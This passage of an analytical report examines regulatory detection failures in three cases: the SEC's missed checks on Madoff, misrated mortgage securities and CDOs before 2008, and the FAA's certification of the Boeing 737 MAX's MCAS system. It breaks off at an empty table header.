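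The enforcement staff focused mostly on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether the funds had told their investors enough. Two days before they were to question him, they called an official at NASD for help with options. According to passages from OIG-509 in the Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*, the official answered "extremely basic questions" and told them to do more homework first, but they went ahead as planned.

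On Friday 19 May 2006, Madoff testified that all his customers' trades cleared through his account at DTC, and he gave the investigators the account number. He later told Kotz in a prison interview that he had expected them to call DTC that Monday and had thought it was "the end game, over". They never called, and Madoff said in the same interview, "After all this, I got away lucky" (Lincoln Daily News, 2009).

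The SEC staff asked NASD whether Madoff held any options on a particular date. NASD reported that he held none, and the staff did not pursue it further. They also drafted a letter to his supposed trading partners in Europe but decided not to send it.

One SEC official who had worked on an examination of Madoff's firm later married Madoff's niece, and Madoff had sat on SEC advisory committees. Kotz investigated whether improper connections had influenced the SEC's work or senior officials had interfered with it, and found no evidence of either.

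### What DTC would have told them

The Inspector General's consultants later ran the check by comparing DTC's records for 26 January 2005 with trade confirmations that Madoff had sent to Fairfield Sentry, a "feeder fund" that collected investors' money and passed it to him. Madoff claimed to hold 35,682,300 shares in 14 companies for Fairfield. DTC's records showed 90,200 shares in those companies for his whole firm, about one four-hundredth as many.

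The consultants also compared trading volumes. On 14 March 2005, two funds run by another feeder, Kingate, had supposedly traded 1,643,600 shares in the software company Oracle through Madoff. His firm had reported trading about 136,850 Oracle shares for all its customers that day. The claimed volume was higher than the reported volume for every stock on every day the consultants tested.

Unlike the examiners, they knew what they were looking for, and the check had gaps. American records would not include trades in Europe. On some days Madoff also claimed to have moved Fairfield's entire portfolio into US Treasury bills, which he could have held at any number of banks, so a check on one of those dates might have been ambiguous. But before New York opened, the London market in American shares was far too thin to explain the volumes he claimed, and in May 2006 he testified that everything cleared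 through the Depository Trust Company (DTC). After that testimony, one request to DTC would almost certainly have been enough.

The examiners' office said it had too few staff for the number of firms it oversaw. Understaffing may explain the delays, but it is a weaker excuse for not sending a letter that was already written.

### When did the fraud begin?

Madoff said in his guilty plea that the scheme began in 1992, but the government put the start in the early 1970s. Prosecutors at the trial of five of his former employees said there had never been any actual trading, according to Financial Advisor's *Madoff Ponzi Deniers Seek Records to Shield Their $100 Million*.

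Irving Picard, the trustee recovering money for the victims, also argues for an earlier date. His forensic accountant, Bruce Dubinsky, was still giving evidence in January 2026, when the court received the *Declaration of Bruce G. Dubinsky* (Dubinsky, 2026). In his expert report, Dubinsky finds no evidence that any of the customers' trades took place, going back at least to the 1970s. Madoff claimed to follow a different strategy in those years, based on bonds that can be converted into shares.

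Some customers dispute this. Picard sues people who withdrew more than they had put in, and they have a better defence if Madoff really invested their money. Their lawyer, Helen Davis Chaitman, told BusinessLIVE (2018) that she could prove he had bought securities for some of them, and that a firm with such a large legitimate business was not a Ponzi scheme. *Trustee’s Statement of Material Facts in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (Madoff Trustee, 2025) treats that legitimate business as a separate unit from the customers' accounts. One of the former prosecutors said that Madoff's employees had to watch the balance of a single bank account closely, because there were no securities to sell when a customer wanted money.

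All of these people, including Madoff, who is unreliable, have an interest in when the fraud is said to have begun. The earlier dates seem better supported, because if his staff had to forge trading records for Avellino & Bienes in 1992, the trades behind its earlier returns probably never happened either.

Markopolos's submission of May 2000 is the best candidate for the first specific warning, since it named a Ponzi scheme as one of three possibilities. The delays are then:

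| Onset | Warning lag | Response lag | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 (Madoff) | About 8 years | 8 years 7 months | About 16 years |
| End of the 1970s at the latest (Dubinsky) | At least 20 years | 8 years 7 months | At least 29 years |
| Early 1970s, counted from 1972 (US government) | About 28 years | 8 years 7 months | About 36 years |

By a stricter standard, the first specific warning came in October 2005, when Markopolos called a Ponzi scheme highly likely. Using that date would shorten the response lag to a little over three years and add the time removed to the warning lag. Any of these totals is unusually long for a Ponzi scheme.

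No overseer found Madoff's scheme. During the 2008 financial crisis, investors asked to withdraw more money than he had. He confessed to his sons, who reported him, and the SEC and prosecutors charged him the next day.

### The people who stayed away

Many investment firms considered investing with Madoff and declined. Kotz found that they relied on much the same warning signs the SEC had, though they had no power to demand documents. Some did not believe that such a simple strategy could produce such returns. Others could find no one who had traded options with him. Peak Partners, a Geneva firm that invests in other funds, later published a step-by-step account of how one of its partners had reached the right conclusion from facts available to outsiders. Knab reproduced that account after the arrest. Firms that had been fooled had less reason to publish their reasoning. In his own timeline,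 published by Regulatory Compliance Watch, Markopolos says an executive at the Chicago options exchange told him in 2006 that several traders there also thought Madoff was a fraudster.

Firms that avoided Madoff protected their clients but did not stop the fraud. Markopolos wrote in 2001 that none of the derivatives specialists at his firm believed Madoff's figures, yet he was the only one who had spoken out. Suspicion didn't always keep investors away. He described a London fund that had asked to send in outside auditors. Madoff's firm refused, saying that only Madoff's brother could audit performance, and the fund still invested over $200 million. Other investors told Markopolos that Madoff "subsidised" their returns in bad months, which apparently did not alarm them.

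### Was this opaque work?

Markopolos told the SEC that very few people in the world knew the mathematics needed to manage products like Madoff's (quoted in Skinner, 2008). Varma agrees with Markopolos's central point, that the strategy should earn about as much as Treasury bills, but considers it standard material for any course on derivatives.

The SEC could have learned whether the shares existed without settling that question, by comparing a customer's statement with DTC's records. In Risk.net's *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress*, Markopolos suggests the even simpler step of asking traders at the Chicago exchange whether they had ever dealt with Madoff.

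An important part of Madoff's trading was hidden from the feeder funds and their auditors, who had no right to see the depository's records or the data on his trades. The SEC had that right, but its examiners did not know how brokers clear and settle trades, so they did not grasp what Barclays's reply might mean. The trading need not have been opaque to the SEC as a whole. Managers in the examinations office acknowledged afterwards that their own specialists in investment advisers would have known to verify the returns and find out who held the assets, but nobody asked them to help. In 2006 the enforcement staff made Madoff register as an investment adviser, which brought him within those specialists' remit. The specialists had still not examined him when he confessed.

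## Why were the risks in mortgage securities missed before 2008?

Unlike Madoff's customers, whose shares did not exist, the investors who bought American mortgage securities before 2008 owned claims on real loans and had documents describing them. Most of these investors still misjudged the risk. When house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying, many securities with the highest credit rating dropped to "junk" status, and the losses helped cause a worldwide financial crisis.

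The rating agencies relied on estimates of house prices, and of how many borrowers would default at the same time, that turned out to be far too optimistic. Some of the information about the loans was also false. An honest analyst could easily have been wrong about house prices, but the false information got through because somebody misstated the facts or failed to check them.

Nobody oversaw the whole process of turning mortgages into securities, but several groups could check part of it. Bank regulators supervised many of the lenders. The investment banks that assembled the securities could reject bad loans before buying them, and rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's could refuse a security a high rating.

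### Pools and tranches

In securitisation, a lender sells its mortgages to an investment bank, which pools thousands of them and sells investors the right to the borrowers' payments. The bank divides these claims into layers called tranches, which take losses in a fixed order, so some carry more risk than the average loan in the pool and others carry less. The junior tranche takes the first losses and pays the most interest. The senior tranche loses nothing until the tranches below it are worthless.

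*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) uses two $1 loans to show how the safety of a security can depend on whether borrowers default together. Each loan has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The loans are pooled and split into two $1 claims, called tranches. The junior tranche pays only if both borrowers pay, while the senior tranche fails only if both default. If the defaults are unrelated, the junior tranche has a 19% chance of failing and the senior tranche has a 1% chance, a tenth of the risk of either loan. But if both borrowers work at the same factory and would default only if it closed, the senior tranche fails 10% of the time, as often as each loan.

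The safety of a senior tranche therefore depends on the correlation between defaults, meaning how far they tend to happen together.

Government-sponsored agencies such as Fannie Mae bought and pooled mortgages that met their standards. Wall Street banks pooled subprime mortgages, which went to borrowers who fell short of those standards. Lenders made about $97 billion of subprime loans in 1996 and about $600 billion in 2006, when these loans were 22% of all new mortgages. Charles Prince, a former chief executive of Citigroup, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up, that securitisation was like a factory line whose raw material got worse as output grew.

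Few buyers could assess thousands of loans for themselves. Lewis Ranieri, a pioneer of the market, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that when he first presented the idea of private mortgage securities to policymakers, they asked how buyers would cope with anything so complicated. Part of the answer was to have specialists rate the securities, so that investors could rely on those ratings instead of their own analysis.

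### Securities made from other securities

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of debts that a bank has divided into tranches. The debts can themselves be tranches of other pools. According to Moody's figures that Coval and colleagues cite, CDOs built from other structured securities grew from 2.6% of the total by value in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

Suppose a bank pools 100 mortgages of $200,000 each, and every default costs the pool $100,000 after the sale of the house. The junior tranche covers the first 6% of losses, which is enough for 12 defaults. The middle tranche covers the next 6%, and the senior tranche is the remaining 88%. The bank does this 40 times, then pools the 40 middle tranches into a CDO with the same three layers. If the same number of borrowers default in every pool, and leaving interest aside, the losses are:

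| Defaults per 100 loans | Loss on each pool | Loss on each pool's senior tranche | Loss on the CDO's senior tranche |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6% | None | None |
| 15 | 7.5% | None | 15% |
| 18 | 9% | None | 43% |
| 24 | 12% | None | 100% |

If three more loans in every hundred default, each pool loses another 1.5% of its value, but the safest investors in the CDO lose 15%. The CDO contains only the slices that absorb losses between 6% and 12% of each pool's value, so a loss that is small relative to the whole pool can wipe out much of a slice.

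The CDO looks safe as long as heavy defaults in one pool are independent of those in the others. If two of the 40 pools have 24 defaults each while the rest have 12 or fewer, the CDO loses 5% of its value, and its own junior tranche absorbs the whole loss. The senior tranche loses money only when all the pools have heavy defaults together.

Coval and colleagues simulated a similar structure, with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and defaults within a pool had a correlation of 0.2. On those assumptions, each pool's middle tranche received the lowest investment-grade rating, and the middle tranche of a CDO built from those tranches received AAA, the highest rating.

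Doubling the chance of default from 5% to 10% reduced the expected payoff of the original pools' senior tranches by 0.01% and that of their middle tranches by 8%, but it halved the expected payoff of the CDO's AAA middle tranche. An increase to 7.5% was enough to lower that tranche's rating from AAA to the BBB range, near the bottom of investment grade. Raising the correlation within pools from 0.2 to 0.6, with the default rate unchanged, reduced its expected payoff by 25%.

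The CDO's senior tranche kept its AAA rating in all three tests. But the simulation treats the pools as unrelated, which understates the tranche's risk, because a nationwide fall in house prices would hit all the pools at once.

### What the rating agencies had to guess

The agencies had learned their trade by rating companies one at a time, which did not require estimating how far defaults would coincide. Rating CDOs did, and the agencies had little history to use because large-scale subprime lending was new. Many of the mortgages in a pool also came from the same areas and around the same time, so the borrowers were more likely to get into trouble together.

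The risk in mortgage securities depended on house prices. A borrower who loses his job while prices are rising can usually sell the house and repay the loan. If prices have fallen, he may owe more than the house is worth, and so may his neighbours. Years of rising prices therefore made risky loans look safe, and rating agencies could learn very little from the records of those years about what would happen if prices fell.

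A rating also measures how likely a loss is, but not when it would come. Coval and colleagues compare a bond that fails only after an earthquake with a senior tranche that fails only in a severe slump. The two might deserve the same rating, but the tranche should pay more interest because it fails when an investor's other assets are also losing value. Coval and colleagues argue that senior CDO tranches paid too little for this risk.

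The agencies also had a financial reason to give high ratings. Moody's earned 44% of its 2006 revenue from rating structured products, compared with 32% from corporate bonds. UT News' *Lending Fraud Could Wreck Economy Again* (2020), an article on finance professor John Griffin's work, reports that agencies often raised ratings by adjusting their standard models. It cites one study in which a typical AAA security would have been rated BBB without the adjustments. If that is right, some apparent model errors were deliberate.

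### False information about the loans

Suppose a couple buy a $300,000 house with a first mortgage of $240,000, a second of $45,000 and $15,000 of their own money. A 5% fall in the house's price wipes out their stake. If the documents for the security leave out the second mortgage (a "second lien"), investors will think the couple have a $60,000 stake and that it would take a 20% fall to wipe it out.

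In *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015) compared what sellers had told investors with independent information about the same loans. They found that 7–14% of loans had false information about the borrower's stake in the property, and that these loans defaulted 70% more often than similar ones. They found the problem in securities from every reputable bank they examined. They concluded that the false information had probably entered late in the chain between borrower and investor.

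Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, looked for three signs of misreporting:

- an unreported second lien
- a buyer who had falsely claimed that he would live in the house
- an inflated appraisal of what the house was worth

According to a news story reposted by APAC Financial Markets (2015), a property-tax bill that the county posted to another address counted as a sign of a possible false claim of residence. An appraisal counted as inflated if it was at least 20% above a computer model's estimate. About 48% of the loans had at least one of three signs, including these two, and borrowers with these loans were 51% more likely to fall behind on payments.

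Much of the gap between 7–14% and 48% probably comes from what each team counted. Researchers can look up an unreported second lien, but they identify an inflated appraisal by comparing it with a model's estimate, which may be wrong for a particular house.

Some of the people involved must have known about the unreported second liens, because in two-thirds of these cases the same lender had made both loans. UT News reports that many investment banks later admitted, in settlements with the Department of Justice, that they had knowingly put false figures in the documents they gave investors.

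However, deceiving investors can't have been the only cause. *Misreporting of Second Liens in Portfolio Mortgages and Privately Securitized Mortgages*, a preliminary draft by Yavas and Zhu, compares loans that banks had sold with loans they had kept. More than 40% of second liens were underreported, and the problem appeared in both groups. A bank has no reason to deceive itself about its own loans, so some of the information may have been missing because borrowers hid debts or lenders kept poor records.

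### What the loan reviewers found

Investment banks often hired a firm to check a sample of the loans in a mortgage pool before they bought it. Clayton Holdings was the largest of these firms. Its former president, Keith Johnson, testified to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) about what Clayton's staff had seen at the height of the boom.

Clayton reviewed more than 911,000 loans between January 2006 and June 2007, according to HousingWire's *Rating agencies disregarded mortgage quality risks, former Clayton exec says*. Only 54% met the standards its clients advertised to investors. HousingWire calls the other 46% "bad loans", although Clayton rejected only 28% of the total. Its clients bought 39% of the rejected loans anyway, or roughly 100,000.

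The loans that Clayton never looked at may have mattered more. Suppose a bank is considering a pool of 1,000 mortgages and has 100 of them checked. Clayton rejects 28, and the bank sends back 17 and keeps 11. It also buys the 900 that nobody checked, about 250 of which would have failed if the sample was typical. (The proportion would be lower if the bank had deliberately sent Clayton its riskiest-looking loans.)

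Vicki Beal, a Clayton executive, said in *Testimony of Vicki Beal* that clients used the firm's findings to identify problems and negotiate a lower price for a pool of loans. They did not hire Clayton to say whether a loan was good or bad. A bank that discovered bad loans could therefore pay less for them and still sell the securities to investors who had not seen the findings. The Columbia Journalism Review accused Wall Street firms of doing this.

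Clayton complained that analysts had misinterpreted its reports, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Clayton Defends Non-Agency MBS Due Diligence* (2010). A loan can miss a lender's guidelines and still be sound, so a 46% failure rate does not mean that 46% of borrowers were likely to default. But the banks did have good reason to doubt their own descriptions of the loans. Johnson also told the Commission that the three big rating agencies had dismissed evidence of poor loan quality.

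### Warnings, losses and downgrades

*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes lending problems at Long Beach, a subprime lender owned by Washington Mutual, then one of the largest American savings banks. An internal review of Long Beach's lending in the first quarter of 2003 found critical errors in 109 of 271 loans, or 40%. Washington Mutual's legal department stopped Long Beach from securitising more loans until it improved. State and federal regulators raised concerns about Long Beach's loan sales in a joint report that year. Between 2004 and 2008, the federal regulator for savings banks recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual and Long Beach, but it did not use its enforcement powers to make the bank correct them.

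In September 2004 Chris Swecker, an assistant director of the FBI, warned publicly that mortgage fraud could become an epidemic. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, as reproduced in emptywheel's *Working Thread on FCIC Report* (2011), banks' reports of suspected mortgage fraud grew 20-fold between 1996 and 2005 and more than doubled again by 2009.

Lenders were failing by April 2007, when the large subprime lender New Century filed for bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve and other regulators saw trouble coming in housing, but the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that they expected the damage to be contained. On 10 July 2007, Moody's downgraded hundreds of subprime securities. During 2007, it downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs based on mortgages and other consumer loans, and 14% of those initially rated AAA. Issuance of structured products fell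 from about $100 billion a quarter in early 2007 to less than $5 billion a quarter in early 2008.

July 2007 is a reasonable date for recognition of the rating error, because the agencies then began to correct their own ratings on a large scale. The date of onset is much harder to settle. Each loan and each CDO had its own starting date, and the confidence in house prices had none. The answer changes the delay enormously:

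| Event counted as onset | Date | Time to July 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks are already building CDOs from other structured securities | 1998 | About 9 years |
| Long Beach makes the loans that its own reviewers reject | Early 2003 | More than 4 years |
| A bank sells a new CDO at the end of the boom | January 2007 | 6 months |

Counting from 1998 means treating the method as flawed from the start, although it did little harm while the market was small. Counting from the last date is right for somebody who bought that CDO, but it makes the agencies look quick to correct an error they had been repeating for years.

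The false loan information has a different history. The Long Beach review was a specific warning about one lender, and within the year it reached people with the power to act. Swecker's warning covered the whole country but concerned fraud in lending, not its effect on securities. Clayton's findings connected the fraud to the securities. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, those findings received public attention from New York's attorney general about two and a half years before the Commission's hearing in September 2010. That was early 2008, five years after the Long Beach review and too late for anyone who already owned the securities.

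### Did investors know what a fall in prices would do?

In *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012), Foote, Gerardi and Willen argue that borrowers and investors made logical decisions based on mistaken beliefs about house prices. On this view, investors understood that a fall in prices would bring heavy losses but thought a fall was unlikely.

An investor might expect a fall in house prices to destroy 20% of a mortgage pool's value and put the chance of a fall at 5%. Her expected loss is then 1%, which a little extra interest will cover. If the chance is really 40%, her expected loss is 8%. More honest documents or simpler securities would not have corrected that mistake. Foote and colleagues do not claim to know where the optimism came from, but they think financial innovation explains it no better than it explains the seventeenth-century Dutch tulip bubble.

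The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013) used a similar argument against an early version of the work by Piskorski and colleagues, concluding that deception had little or no effect on investors' decisions. The Atlanta Fed's *Misrepresentation or a Failure in Due Diligence* (2013) made the same objection to Griffin and Maturana. It argued that investors had distrusted the sellers' figures and still forecast defaults accurately, and suggested treating the misreporting as a measure of how carelessly lenders had checked their loans.

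A later study casts doubt on whether investors had allowed for the false information. *Collateral misreporting in the residential mortgage-backed security market* (Kruger and Maturana, 2021) found that 45% of appraisals for house purchases exactly matched the purchase price, and that appraisals almost never came in below it. Signs of an inflated appraisal predicted delinquency and losses on the securities. Borrowers with such appraisals paid higher interest rates, so lenders seem to have recognised the extra risk, but the prices of the securities barely reflected it. Investors may have distrusted all the figures equally, but if so they could not tell the worse pools from the better ones.

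The misreporting figures also allow a rough estimate of the harm that false information could have done by itself. If 7–14% of loans default 70% more often than they should, total defaults rise by 5–10%. On Griffin and Maturana's broader measure, 48% of loans were 51% more likely to become delinquent, which implies an increase of about 24%. In the example of the 40 pools, a 24% increase would raise defaults from 12 to 15 per hundred loans. The pools' senior tranches would lose nothing, but the CDO's senior tranche would lose 15% even if house prices did not fall. This is probably an upper estimate, because it assumes that misreporting caused the whole difference, and losses on the scale of 2008 required a fall in house prices.

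The two problems may have reinforced each other. In *Did dubious mortgage origination practices distort house prices?*, Griffin and Maturana (2016) found that house prices rose 75% more from 2003 to 2006 in areas with many misreporting lenders than in other areas, and fell 90% more from 2007 to 2012. If easy credit from those lenders pushed prices up, the false information helped create the optimism that Foote and colleagues blame.

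Foote and colleagues' argument is more convincing for ordinary mortgage securities than for CDOs. A CDO investor who feared a 10% fall in house prices still had to work out how it would affect dozens of pools, and whether the losses would stop just below her tranche or wipe it out. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission was less forgiving than Foote and colleagues, calling the crisis avoidable and blaming people who had ignored warnings, not "computer models gone haywire".

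### How much did the safest securities lose?

Lenders issued about $5.8 trillion of private mortgage securities between 1987 and 2013, according to NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*, and most had AAA ratings. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found that the AAA securities had lost only 2.3% on average by 2013. The subprime ones did particularly well, despite having the worst reputation. They conclude that the misrating of AAA securities was modest, and they doubt that bad ratings were a major cause of the crisis.

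A loss of 2.3% is still large for a AAA security. Fitch, the third big rating agency, put the chance of a AAA corporate bond defaulting within ten years at 0.19%, so even if every default wiped out the whole investment, the average loss would be less than a tenth as large. But Fitch's figure averages over good and bad decades, and these securities had just been through one of the worst housing slumps on record, so Ospina and Uhlig's word "modest" seems fair.

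Their result also fits the simulation by Coval and colleagues, in which large errors barely affected the senior tranches of the original pools. Ospina and Uhlig studied securities made directly from mortgages, while the worst failures were in CDOs made from the lower tranches of those securities. Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 CDO tranches in 2007 that were initially rated AAA, and 27 of them were later downgraded to junk. An index of BBB mortgage securities, which were usually used to make these CDOs, fell from over 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008.

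The losses up to 2013 also don't measure much of what made 2008 dangerous. Many firms that made and packaged these mortgages relied on short-term loans that they had to keep renewing. A firm that could not renew its loans had to sell its securities at whatever price it could get that month, even if the mortgage borrowers went on to repay most of what they owed.

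## How did the 737 MAX flight-control flaw get through certification?

The danger in mortgage securities appeared only when house prices fell nationwide, but a single faulty sensor could make the Boeing 737 MAX dangerous. If that sensor failed on the passenger jet, which entered service in May 2017, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could repeatedly push the nose down. Most pilots did not know the software existed. Two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board.

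The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify any new American airliner before airlines can fly it. Much of what is known about its dealings with Boeing comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the Republican members called it "partisan". That objection matters more for the report's conclusions about motive than for its chronology, which rests largely on Boeing's e-mails and design documents.

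### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Airbus was offering airlines a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing did not think it had time to design a new plane, so it decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the 737, a model first certified in 1967. The existing engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, compared with at least 28 inches on Boeing's 787. To make the new ones fit, Boeing mounted them further forward and higher.

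This changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the plane stalls. When the MAX's nose was already high, extra thrust from the engines pushed it higher still. In one mandatory FAA test manoeuvre, pilots also felt the control column's resistance slacken as they pulled it back, although the rules require a smooth response. Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software.

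MCAS reads the angle of attack from a sensor on the side of the fuselage. If the angle is too high, MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. As long as the sensor works, the reading falls as the nose drops, and MCAS stops.

Suppose the plane's true angle of attack is 5 degrees but the sensor is stuck at 25. MCAS pushes the nose down and the pilots pull it back up. The sensor still reads 25 degrees, so MCAS pushes the nose down again. The MAX had a sensor on each side, and comparing the two would have revealed the fault, but MCAS used only one at a time. The pilots could stop it with two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser controls, if they worked out what was happening soon enough.

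### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of every aircraft, so the law lets it delegate some of the work to qualified people at the manufacturer. At Boeing these people, called authorised representatives, were employees who checked on the FAA's behalf that the company's designs met FAA rules. The FAA has delegated work in some form for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same, partly because a manufacturer's engineers know the product best.

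The FAA's current delegation programme, which dates from 2005, was meant to let manufacturers approve familiar designs so that the FAA's own engineers could focus on new or safety-critical ones. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing, or 32%. By November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure agreed with other investigations that the FAA had delegated some work it should have kept, although the 12 tasks it did keep may have been the most important. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought it more attention from the FAA's engineers.

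The representatives had a conflict of interest. In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of respondents said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing FAA staff warned the agency that it was relying too heavily on audits after certification, which were unlikely to find unsafe features. Their warning was about the system of oversight, not MCAS.

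Having the FAA's own engineers do more of the review might not have been enough. In a separate dispute over the MAX, they argued that fragments from an exploding engine could damage the cable that controls the rudder. At least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, recommended against accepting the design, but senior managers overruled them.

### What people at Boeing knew

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In a December 2011 contract, it agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each plane if the FAA required such training. Southwest had firm orders for 200 planes and options on another 191, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a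 "design objective". Anything that looked like a new function for pilots to learn could have led the FAA to require it.

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unprompted in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing later described the test as a "slow reaction time scenario", so the pilot may have delayed on purpose. Either way, the test showed that a crew who took ten seconds to understand the problem could lose the plane. Boeing included the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018.

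Engineers had also designed a warning light for MCAS that month, but Boeing later used the light for an older function called Speed Trim instead. The light would have come on when MCAS failed to activate, but in both crashes MCAS activated when it should not have. The light would at least have shown pilots that the system existed.

In June 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim. According to the minutes of their meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". One of the authorised representatives agreed with the plan.

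On 17 December 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". MCAS did have this vulnerability, and Boeing delivered the plane without fixing it.

On 30 March 2016, Teal and the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed, because the MAX did not yet meet the FAA's requirements for handling near a stall. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Teal later told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, and that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me".

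Within hours of that approval, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the manual for flight crews. The FAA agreed.

A test flight in June 2016 nearly revealed the whole problem. MCAS worked against the pilot's attempts to adjust the stabiliser. An authorised representative raised concerns about this and about faulty sensor readings, but colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted them. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, but added that a pilot who kept fighting MCAS might eventually end up in "a large mistrim", with the stabiliser far out of position. Roughly the same thing happened on both flights that crashed.

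### What reached the FAA

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, since it approved its removal from the manual. Much of what would have made the system look dangerous arrived late or not at all:

| Information | When Boeing had it | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-second delay could be catastrophic | November 2012 | No evidence that Boeing told the FAA |
| Staff wanted to avoid calling MCAS a new function | June 2013 | No evidence that the representative who agreed told the FAA |
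| A representative had asked about the single sensor | December 2015 | Boeing did not pass on the concern |
| MCAS had become more powerful | March 2016 | The officials who approved the manual change learned after the first crash |
| Boeing had not redone its failure analysis | 2016 | Boeing acknowledged it in December 2018 |

At least four authorised representatives knew about the simulator result. Boeing told the House committee that it had found no record of sharing the documents containing the result with the FAA, and that it had not been required to share them. The representatives also had no specific duty to pass on the concerns about the sensor. Some of their failures to inform the FAA therefore broke no rule, even though keeping the FAA informed was a large part of their purpose.

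The FAA also failed to put together what its staff knew. The offices that dealt with different parts of the MAX communicated poorly, and the committee found that the agency had asked too few questions about the design and the training. Officials approved removing MCAS from the manual without knowing that it was no longer such a minor background function. The change might have seemed reasonable to them because they thought MCAS was still the weaker version.

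The FAA certified the MAX on 8 March 2017 by amending the 737's existing certificate, so the plane did not have to meet every newer safety rule. An expert committee set up by the US transportation secretary asked a wide range of aviation experts whether certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would have made it safer, and reported that they all said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the plane called this conclusion "utterly incorrect", because the amended certificate had let Boeing avoid installing modern crew-alerting systems.

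Better alerts might well have reduced the pilots' confusion. A new certificate could also have encouraged engineers, who had treated MCAS as a small addition, to study it together with the rest of the plane. But Boeing employees would still have been acting for the FAA, and no rule would have made them report the simulator test.

### Did Boeing mean to deceive the FAA?

The House committee accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment". The minutes from June 2013 are good evidence that some staff chose a description partly to avoid scrutiny. Forkner's messages also show that he strongly opposed simulator training. In March 2017 he wrote that Boeing would go "face to face" with any regulator who tried to require it, and that December he boasted to a colleague about how much money he was saving the company.

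Boeing's then chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, wrote to Congress that MCAS really was an extension of Speed Trim. The timing of events on 30 March 2016 looks suspicious, but investigators could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the redesign with the request about the manual. Teal approved the system without knowing its main weaknesses, which also counts against a single deliberate plan. People at Boeing knew different parts of the problem, and some had a reason not to look for the rest.

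The evidence of concealment is stronger for a different fault. The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but this alert did not work on more than 80% of the planes. Boeing knew this by August 2017 but decided to postpone the repair until 2020. It kept delivering planes and never sent airlines a notice it had drafted. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, but it was part of the design the agency had approved.

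Federal prosecutors charged Boeing in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but a judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the Justice Department's request, before the company went to trial.

### The first crash

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the plane's next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the cutout switches. They landed safely. In the maintenance log, the captain recorded the warnings he had seen but did not mention the switches.

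The next morning the same plane took off as Lion Air flight 610 with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and after 13 minutes the plane crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

Some people blamed the airline and its pilots. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and investigators found that photographs meant to document the mechanic's work showed a different plane. The earlier flight also showed that a crew could survive the fault, but that crew had help from a third pilot who was not busy flying the plane. The captain of flight 610 was experienced, with more than 5,100 hours on 737s. Chesley Sullenberger, the airline captain who landed a jet on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that pilots should not have to compensate for design flaws.

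On 7 November 2018, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive warning pilots about the danger from false sensor readings. This is the best date for recognition, because the agency had then accepted that the problem existed. The onset could be any of three dates:

| Onset | Warning lag | Response lag | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
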